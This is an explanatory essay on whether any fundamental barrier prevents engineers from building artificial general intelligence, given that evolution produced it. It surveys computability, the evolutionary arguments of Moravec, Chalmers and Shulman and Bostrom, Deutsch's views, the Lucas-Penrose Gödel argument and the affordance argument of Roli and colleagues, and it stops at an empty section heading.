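# Is there a barrier to building general intelligence? What evolution achieved and what human design has not

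## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine that could learn and solve problems as widely as a person can. For most of the history of computing, nobody came close to building one. Yet about eight billion people have general intelligence, and each of them grew from a single cell whose DNA no one designed. Natural selection, the process by which variants that leave more offspring spread through a population, shaped that DNA over billions of years without foresight. Engineers have been trying to build general intelligence since the 1950s. The question is whether their long failure reflects a fundamental difference between machines and organisms or only poor methods.

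Dehghani (2017) writes in *Design of the Artificial* that evolution created general intelligence by trial and error, while the human quest for it "has been troubled with repeated failures". In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist David Deutsch wrote that a human brain is the only known kind of object that can work out why there are infinitely many prime numbers, or send itself into space and come back unharmed.

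### General intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks, most importantly new ones, as people can. A program that beats every human chess player but can learn nothing else does not have it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether such intelligence pays off in evolution, describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others, such as making clothes, farming and navigation.

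Hendrycks, Song and colleagues made the idea testable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They set the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divided it into ten abilities, using a model of the human mind that psychologists built from a century of test results. The abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems and storing new information in long-term memory, and each counts for a tenth of the score. The score leaves out motor skill and touch because it is meant to measure the mind.

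Some researchers deny that people are general at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes that objection to several well-known definitions of AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" does not name a mathematical property, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and because their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks they face in their surroundings. Both points are fair, but they change the puzzle little. Whatever we call it, people have something that lets the same person learn calculus and carpentry, and machines lacked it for decades.

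A proof that no machine can be good at every conceivable task would not rule out a machine as versatile as a person, since no person is good at every conceivable task either. Tooby (2015) made this point about evolution in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, writing that human brains never had to solve "the general class of all hypothetically possible computational problems" to exist.

### What DNA does and does not do

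DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit. Cells use some stretches of the sequence as templates for making proteins, and other stretches help to control when and where those proteins are made. An organism's complete set of DNA is its genome. Popular accounts often describe the genome as a blueprint, but *The Genomic Code* (2024) explains why the comparison is misleading. Each part of an architect's blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, and the drawing usually leaves out how to build it. A genome contains no such picture of the finished body. It shapes the body only through development, as cells divide, respond to their neighbours and switch genes on and off.

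The development that DNA directs before birth produces an infant who cannot yet do algebra. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience outside education. "DNA achieves general intelligence" is therefore shorthand for a much longer process that also needs a body, years of learning and a culture to learn from. A machine that needs human teaching or writings does not for that reason fall short of what DNA does, because people need them too.

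Growing a mind is also different from designing one. Turing imagined biologists rearing a complete person from a single skin cell. He thought this would be "deserving of the very highest praise" but would not count as constructing a thinking machine. The biologists would have used the genome without knowing how to make a mind themselves. Turing limited his question to digital computers, and the question about human design is limited to them too.

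### Computation

Whether a computer could have general intelligence depends partly on what computers can do at all. Turing gave the standard answer in 1936 by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next.

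The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers. To add 3 and 4, the tape holds four 1s, then a single 0, then five 1s. Each number is written with one more 1 than its value, so that zero also leaves a mark. The machine starts in state A, with its head on the leftmost 1.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to B |
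| B | write 1, move right, go to C | keep the 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | keep the 0, move right, go to D | keep the 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the gap and fills it with a 1, then moves back and erases one more. After twelve steps, none of which requires understanding what a number is, the tape holds an unbroken row of eight 1s, which represents 7.

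A problem is *computable* if a Turing machine can work out the answer by following a step-by-step procedure. The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so a computable problem may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Some problems are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever stop. A single "universal" machine can imitate all the others by reading their rule tables from its own tape, which is why one computer can run any program that fits in its memory.

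Writers on AI often overstate these results. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) distinguishes this from a much stronger claim about physics, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, brains included, to any desired accuracy. The arguments of 1936 do not support the stronger claim, which remains an open question. Deutsch treats a very similar claim as settled by the known laws of physics and concludes that AGI "must be possible". Physics does not yet justify that much confidence, although nobody has produced a real physical system that contradicts the claim.

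General intelligence is a matter of what a system can learn and do, not whether it is conscious. Searle (2002) points out that a person and a computer can run the same algorithm for long division, the person consciously and the computer not. Deutsch suspects that the problem of subjective experience is closely tied to that of AGI, and perhaps whoever solves one will have to solve the other. But a machine could have general intelligence while the question of whether it feels anything remained open.

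### Three explanations of failure

A *barrier in principle* is a fact of logic, mathematics or physics that stops any computer system from having general intelligence. If some essential part of human thought were uncomputable, for example, no amount of speed or memory would help. A *barrier in practice* means that such a system is possible, but no process that people could carry out with the time, data and computing available to them would produce it. A *gap in methods* means only that people have not yet found or assembled the necessary techniques or resources.

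From the outside, a gap in methods can look like a barrier. Dehghani retells an example from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, in which someone has to find the one correct setting of 1,000 on/off switches. If the only feedback is whether the whole combination is right, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings to try, and the search takes roughly 10³⁰¹ seconds. If each switch can be checked separately, the job takes about 500 seconds when they are checked one at a time and about one second when they are checked all at once. Someone who watched the first method fail for fifty years might well conclude that the task was hopeless, even though anyone who could get feedback on partial success would finish it in minutes.

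The claim that AI has failed so far fits all three explanations. Engineers would have failed if general intelligence were uncomputable, if it were computable but required an impractical amount of computation, or, for a time, if they merely lacked the right idea. In 2012 Deutsch accepted that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and remarked that this came as no surprise to those who think AGI impossible. He himself blamed bad philosophy and thought a single idea might be all that was missing. Tooby wrote of "an implacable, invisible barrier" to finding one master algorithm for intelligence. He advised bundling many specialised programs together, as evolution had done, so his barrier amounts to a gap in methods, although the phrase suggests a barrier in principle.

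### Designing a mind and designing a search

Comparing engineers with evolution conflates two ways of trying to build a mind. Engineers could try to design the mind part by part and write out how it works, or they could try to design a process that finds one. Only the second approach resembles natural selection.

Turing estimated the work needed to write out a mind by hand. His target was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits would play it well. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He thought a faster method was desirable.

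The quicker method was to build a "child machine", a simple learner that the experimenter would program, teach and test, then alter and try again. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to cure it, whereas mutations arise by chance. He did not consider his own small trial really successful. The plan also depended on his guess that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If evolution instead gave the brain many specialised mechanisms, as Tooby believes, the experimenter would have much more to find.

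Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This weakens a familiar argument for pessimism, which is that nobody understands how the brain works. That ignorance is a grave obstacle to designing a mind part by part, but a much smaller one to finding one by search, since natural selection produced minds without any understanding. Deutsch would disagree. He holds that without the right theory of how minds create knowledge, one cannot even guess what an AGI program has to do, and he compares attempts to turn rewards and punishments into ideas with treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Later developments have gone against him on that point, because today's AI systems are produced by training, without a finished theory of thought.

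### The record of failure, and its end

The field's founders were optimistic. In 1950 Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study by ten men and expected a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. They already thought the main obstacle was a gap in methods, namely "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had.

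Repeated disappointments followed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had made the major impact its promoters had promised, and the government ended support for AI research at most British universities. Expert systems, which reason using large sets of if-then rules, spread through industry in the 1980s and for a while looked like the future of AI. At a meeting in 1984, researchers who remembered the cuts of the 1970s warned that enthusiasm was again out of control. They used the term "AI winter" for a collapse in funding and interest, and another such collapse came before the decade ended.

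The premise that attempts to build general intelligence have failed completely is out of date in December 2026. On the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025), which is no longer a current model, scored 57 per cent. The gains were uneven, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats persistent, adaptive behaviour over long periods as something researchers are still working towards. The question is now about the abilities that machines still lack. Anyone who believes in a barrier has to say which of these it blocks, and why it did not block the abilities that machines have already gained.

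## The argument that evolution's success shows machines can do it

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it. For general intelligence, the example is the human brain, which evolved without anyone planning it. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to build something comparable.

### From evolved to designed

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He treated technology and biological evolution as two versions of one process, in which many variants compete, the best survive and later designs combine earlier successes. In both, the number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts, so no search could find a complicated device by trying every arrangement.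 Building in stages avoids this problem, much as Ashby's solver gets through 1,000 switches by checking them one at a time. Life went from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and whole animals, and each stage started from parts that already worked.

Moravec concluded from this that if something is too hard for our technology to design, we should not expect to find it in nature either, so designing the equal of something we do find there is "not an impossibly difficult task". He added that intelligence had evolved more than once. The ancestors of octopuses split from ours when animals had only a primitive net of nerves, yet one filmed octopus worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside.

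Moravec also thought machines would soon match human intelligence. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) he compared the task to inventing aircraft after birds had shown that flight was possible, and blamed the field's disappointing progress largely on slow computers. The PDP-10, the standard machine for AI research, took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel picture. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. He believed engineers could close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". That did not happen, and in an article from the late 1990s he expected cheap machines with enough computing power to match the brain to arrive in the 2020s.

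*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), probably by John McCarthy, one of the planners of the Dartmouth project, doubts that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also expresses confidence that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Moravec and the commenter therefore agreed that there was no barrier in principle, but disagreed about whether the field lacked processing power or ideas. Moravec's rule cannot settle this disagreement, and it gives no dates.

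In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated the evolutionary argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, we can produce it in machines before long, by which he meant within centuries. He concluded that such machines will exist before long unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build them. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution needed no intelligence or foresight, so people, who can use both, should in principle be much faster.

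Chalmers then qualified both premises by specifying that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, but the inference that engineers could do what evolution did becomes easier to accept. He admitted that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date". He still thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

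### The premise that carries the weight

"Before long" hides a good deal in Chalmers's version. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spelled out the missing steps in what they called the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to do so.
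3. If it was non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably complete it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom consider the first premise well established and are willing to grant the fourth. "Non-hard" here means that small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would eventually produce something like us. The evolution of intelligence on Earth does not establish this, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question (an observation selection effect).

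Even if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, the conclusion about engineers still depends entirely on premise 3, which nothing in biology guarantees. A river cut the Grand Canyon without foresight, but a crew with shovels could not do the same in a year. Evolution had a planet full of organisms and hundreds of millions of years of nervous systems to work with, and a task that is easy with those resources could be infeasible in a laboratory.

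Shulman and Bostrom therefore warn that optimism about engineers needs evidence "from outside the evolutionary argument". Without it, the argument is largely circular. They also point out that someone with enough faith in AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since brilliant researchers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search. The argument is most useful to people with less faith in engineers, who think engineers can probably match natural selection but are unsure how hard the problem is.

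The premise can be read as a claim about algorithms. Among all possible programs, some would produce human-level intelligence on affordable hardware, and the premise requires that a reasonable search can find one. Step-by-step improvement can work if slightly better programs tend to lie close to slightly worse ones, but it fails if good programs are rare and isolated. Evolution's success is some evidence that good programs can be reached step by step, provided that this success did not depend on great luck.

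### Why engineers might do better than evolution, or worse

Natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It favours whatever leaves more offspring, and greater intelligence often means fewer offspring, because bigger brains use energy and slow maturation. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of selection's effect is on unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, an engineer who ran an artificial version could reward intelligence alone. The engineer could also make the tests gradually harder and change the method when the search stopped making progress.

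Engineers can also start from what already exists. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, which may have taken evolution a large part of its history to develop. Moravec emphasized that people can share ideas across different lines of work, whereas an octopus cannot borrow a useful brain structure from a crow. People can also predict how a simple trial will turn out before they run it.

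Evolution, however, had a ready-made world in which to test organisms, while engineers have to simulate a world or build robots to act in this one. Shulman and Bostrom considered a separate argument, that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, and found that a straightforward rerun would need far more computing power than anyone could expect to have. They relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on a particular method. Engineers can also put all their effort into a design that works well at first but can't be improved much further, although people are better than evolution at switching approaches.

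Selecting for intelligence alone assumes that engineers can recognise it when it appears. Deutsch disputes this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), arguing that a thinking program has no fixed, testable criterion of success, because thinking includes making up new goals and dropping old ones. He concludes that researchers will have to stop setting an objective and training a program to meet it. He also doubts that evolution selected for inventiveness. Early people went through hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, so he thinks their creativity spread because it let them work out what their elders were doing and copy it. If he is right, an engineer who rewards inventiveness directly is using a method that evolution never used. The method could still work, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings, but evolution's success would be weaker evidence that the engineer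 will succeed.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a critic of Chalmers, raised another objection, that evolution may have needed so much complexity that no artificial process could match it in the time available. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that engineers need only a process that resembles evolution in the relevant respects, and that it could take a quite different path. He admitted he had no knockdown argument. Because of doubts about complexity and luck, he gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind the argument that people could build an AI by simulating a brain.

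The outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom asked for was thin in 2012 but is better now. On the ten-ability test, GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 had two years earlier. Engineers achieved this gain by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, not by repeating evolution. The models therefore drew on the work of minds that had already evolved, but this doesn't count against premise 3, which allows engineers to borrow whatever they like. Still, a large gain on some abilities does not guarantee that the remaining ones will come as easily.

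### The argument from physics

Evolution produced brains, but brains are not obviously computers. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's 2012 essay, suggests that pointing to the brain is enough, since if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. That may be true if "machine" is meant broadly. Chalmers allows that his artificial minds need not be computational. If brains turned out to rely on a process that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might build a device that used the same process. Such a device would count as an artificial mind in Chalmers's sense, but it would not show that a digital computer can have general intelligence.

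Deutsch's argument is meant to cover digital computers. It rests on the principle now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) quotes in his original wording. The principle holds that one universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite resources could produce, including a supernova or a brain. Deutsch had in mind a quantum computer, which exploits the behaviour of matter at very small scales. An ordinary computer can run the same simulations to any desired accuracy, but it may need vastly more time.

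The brain is a physical object, so the principle implies that some program can reproduce what it does to any level of detail, given enough time and memory. Such a program would also reproduce the brain's ability to learn and solve new problems. Therefore at least one program with general intelligence exists, in the same sense that a very large prime number exists before anyone has written it down.

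If the principle is true, there is no fundamental barrier to building general intelligence. In an essay quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says the principle was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. Such a proof is only as secure as the physical laws it starts from, and physicists do not yet have a single theory that covers all of nature. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raise a different objection, arguing that nobody could write the mathematical model that such a simulation requires.

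Even if the principle is true, it offers little practical help. In Joseph Noel Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch explains why universality proves that a program for AGI exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker grants that such a machine could in theory converse in any language and solve physics problems, but begins his reply with "although in practice". "Enough time and memory" could mean more than the universe contains. The program might also be like the correct setting of Ashby's switches, which exists but which blind search would never find.

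The two arguments therefore support each other only in part. The physics argument shows that a computer could in principle have general intelligence, but not that anyone could find or run the program. The evolutionary record shows that it was feasible for evolution to produce general intelligence on at least one planet, in brains made of cells. Concluding that it is feasible for engineers to do the same with computers requires premise 3 of Shulman and Bostrom's argument, which neither physics nor biology establishes.

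### Deutsch on failure and on language models

Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible but has a low opinion of attempts to build it. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He disagreed both with people who thought AGI impossible and with those who thought it imminent. He thought the field lacked an account of how people create new explanations, which he thinks they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He guessed that only one idea was missing, partly because human DNA differs so little from that of chimpanzees.

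Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. In Sana's *David Deutsch* (2025), a podcast interview, he called them very useful and guessed that they had doubled his writing speed, but said their direction was "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Gustav Söderström, co-president of Spotify, suggested that because these systems are loosely modelled on neurons and produce output so like ours, they probably do what we do. Deutsch replied that much of what people do creates no knowledge. Adding 357 to 753 in one's head, he said, is mindless work with a fixed goal, whereas a gardener keeps revising the idea of what the garden should be. He told The Spectator Australia that the AI community is nowhere near achieving AGI and that existing language models are not the way to get there.

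David Deutsch is waiting for a theory that explains what general intelligence is, and he would not accept a machine, however impressive, as the sign of progress instead. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future model. Deutsch argues that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

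This is a more demanding standard than the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, so a machine could have that ability and Deutsch could still deny that it was an AGI. His insistence on a theory is also hard to reconcile with his own account of human origins. He calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought getting started, and nobody had a theory then. He objects to evolving AGIs in a virtual world because success would involve immense suffering, but he does not say it could not work.

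### What would count against the view

If general intelligence turned out to depend on some uncomputable process in the brain, the argument from physics would fail. Chalmers's argument would still hold, but only for machines that could use the same process, which ordinary computers could not. Evidence that evolution had needed extraordinary luck would remove the reason for thinking the problem easy, but it would not show that engineers must fail.

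Premise 3 can be tested most directly. A proof that every practical method of search or learning needs impossible resources to reach human-level intelligence would count against it, but anyone offering that proof would have to explain why it did not also rule out evolution, which did produce such intelligence. "Not extremely difficult" would also be hard to defend if engineers had brain-scale computing power and plentiful data for several decades and still could not build a machine that stores new long-term memories as people do. Even a longer failure could not refute Deutsch's claim that the program exists, because that claim sets no limit on how long people may have to look for it.

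## The argument that no algorithm can do what minds and organisms do

Two groups of writers believe that part of human thought is uncomputable, which would be a barrier in principle for any digital computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose pointed to the way people recognise mathematical truth. The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman point to the more ordinary ability of an animal or a person to find a new use for an object.

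### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose both start from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of starting statements, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Checking a proof in such a system takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic fails to prove at least one true statement about numbers.

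Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns questions about what a system can prove into questions of arithmetic. He then constructed a statement G, called the Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, that proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that the number codes a proof of G. It would then have proved both G and its negation. A consistent system therefore never proves G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

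The reasoning in the last paragraph is mathematical, and any system of ordinary strength can carry it out. Such a system can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is the main problem for Lucas's argument.

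### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel had refuted mechanism, the view that minds are machines. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite set of starting assumptions and types of operation. With enough time and paper, someone could write these down as axioms and rules, and each run of the machine would correspond to a proof.
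2. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

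Lucas argues that giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom only produces a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence of its own. Building in an operation that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever does not help either, because some finite rule must generate the whole series, and a person can apply Gödel's method to the system that includes the rule.

Turing anticipated the objection in 1950. He replied that a person who wins in this way has beaten only one machine and can never beat all machines at once. Lucas thought this missed the point, because a mechanist has to claim that some particular machine is equivalent to the mind. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds its flaw. In a later paper, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he called the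 argument "a schema for constructing a disproof" for whichever machine the mechanist proposes.

### Knowing that one is consistent

A person can be sure that G is true only by being sure that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Lucas concedes that all anyone can prove formally is that if the system is consistent, then it cannot prove G. But the machine can prove that conditional too. The person can go beyond what the machine can prove only by knowing that it is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is "no absolute proof of this".

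Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that those laws led to a contradiction. Anyone who had "seen" the truth of the Gödel sentence for Frege's system would have been mistaken.

Lucas replies that people can sometimes establish a system's consistency from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory. But the outside reasoning must also be consistent, and nobody can check their own mind from outside it. Lucas also denies that people are inconsistent machines, since such a machine would produce both halves of a contradiction, whereas people drop one half when they notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contradiction could lie so deep among a person's beliefs that it never causes trouble. Finally, Lucas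 argues that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. Even if we must, the assumption may still be false.

Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967, which is that one has to understand a machine's program thoroughly to construct its Gödel sentence. If the human mind runs a program, that program may be so complicated that nobody could ever write it out, let alone find its Gödel sentence. Gödel's theorem would then imply only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence. But they would also have to help him show that the program was consistent, which is the original problem.

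People, like the machines Lucas describes, cannot consistently assert certain true sentences. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can assert it without difficulty. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacked.

*A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse". That is fair, at least for AI, because Gödel's theorem restricts only systems that never contradict themselves. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows rules, so it still has a Gödel sentence. But he could call that sentence true only if he knew that the machine would never settle on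 a contradiction. Today's AI systems make mistakes and revise their answers, as mathematicians do, so they are closer to Rogers's machine than to one that generates theorems without error.

Even if the argument worked, it would have little bearing on whether people can build general intelligence. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He admitted that the question the machine fails to answer is trivial. A machine could learn both calculus and carpentry without ever recognising that its own Gödel sentence is true. Testing a consistent machine on that sentence wouldn't settle the dispute either, because people who think machines can have minds also expect it to fail.

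### Penrose and the physics of the brain

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his later version, a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a formal system F captures a mathematician's powers of reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that the mathematician is F. The mathematician then knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence, yet F′ was supposed to cover everything the mathematician could know on the assumption of being F. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

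This version does not require anyone to write out the mathematician's program, so Benacerraf's objection is much weaker against it. It does depend on the premise that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound, which is a stronger claim than consistency. Chalmers argued in 1995 that this premise alone leads to a contradiction, even without the assumption that the mathematician is a machine. If so, Penrose's contradiction is no reason to reject that assumption.

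Penrose also tried to explain how a physical brain could do something uncomputable. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer. He therefore looked to physics that nobody has yet worked out. In quantum mechanics an object can be in a *superposition*, a combination of several possible states, until it ends up in one of them. Penrose proposed that gravity causes this collapse, after a time of roughly

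τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a very small fixed number, and E measures the gravitational difference between the states. Superpositions that involve more displaced mass therefore collapse sooner. He suggested that the outcome, which standard theory treats as random, follows a rule that no algorithm can reproduce. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he placed the process in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells to keep their shape and move materials around. On their account, moments of consciousness correspond to collapses that happen about forty times a second, or every 25 milliseconds.

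The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum superpositions to last long enough to matter for thought. Collisions with nearby molecules and ions destroy them, a process physicists call decoherence. Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longest-lived superposition would be ten billion times too brief. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, and estimated that superpositions in microtubules last 10 to 100 microseconds. That is still at least 250 times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds, but they hoped that shielding inside the cell would make up the difference.

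Experiments since then have not shown the proposal to be right. The simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts that matter should give off a faint radiation. In 2020, physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that they had found no such radiation, which ruled out that model, though not every variant. In 2024, a group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules have something to do with anaesthesia, but it does not show that they do anything quantum, since the drug could also affect the ordinary transport of materials inside neurons.

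No result of this kind could show that minds do something no algorithm can. A long-lived superposition in a neuron would be a remarkable discovery, but a computer could still simulate it unless its collapse followed an uncomputable rule. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) observe in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that physicists have proved undecidability only in mathematical models of nature, and that every such proof relies on something infinite, such as unlimited precision. They still think researchers should take non-algorithmic cognition seriously. But measurements alone cannot show that a process is uncomputable, because some program can reproduce any finite set of them, if only by storing them in a table. The evidence would have to come indirectly, through a successful physical theory that required an uncomputable process, and Penrose does not yet have such a theory.

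Penrose still has followers among people who study consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, cite him in arguing that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living matter, though they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. However, a machine may not need consciousness for general intelligence.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a biological argument that requires neither Gödel's theorem nor new physics. Their paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, starts from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object or situation offers a particular agent. A step affords climbing, and a locked door is an obstacle to anyone who wants to get in. Affordances depend on the agent's goals and abilities as well as on the object.

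Objects have more uses than their makers intended. A screwdriver can open a can of paint or wedge a door. A cork wrapped in a waxed rag and held in place with duct tape can plug a leaking ceiling. An engine block, designed to drive a car, can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that the number of such uses is indefinite, so nobody can list them all in advance. They also argue that nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, an engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, but we can't infer from its weight that it has a sharp corner that can open a coconut.

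Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations its program defines, which they call its *ontology*. They compare this to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks can make an enormous number of structures, but their shapes and the ways they fit together determine all of them. A person with sticky tape and a knife can ignore those constraints. A planning program could work out that an engine block will open a coconut if someone had told it that the block has hard corners, that hard corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues would not count that as finding a new use, because the answer was already implicit in what the program had been told. They conclude that, since general intelligence requires finding new affordances, no algorithm can have it, and that some behaviour of organisms is not computable.

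Roli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to robots. In their example, a robot has to open a coconut, and the only object available is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that these properties matter and that the block's sliding to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, there may be no sign of progress until the last one works. They say that such a robot could succeed only by "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

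### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be found"

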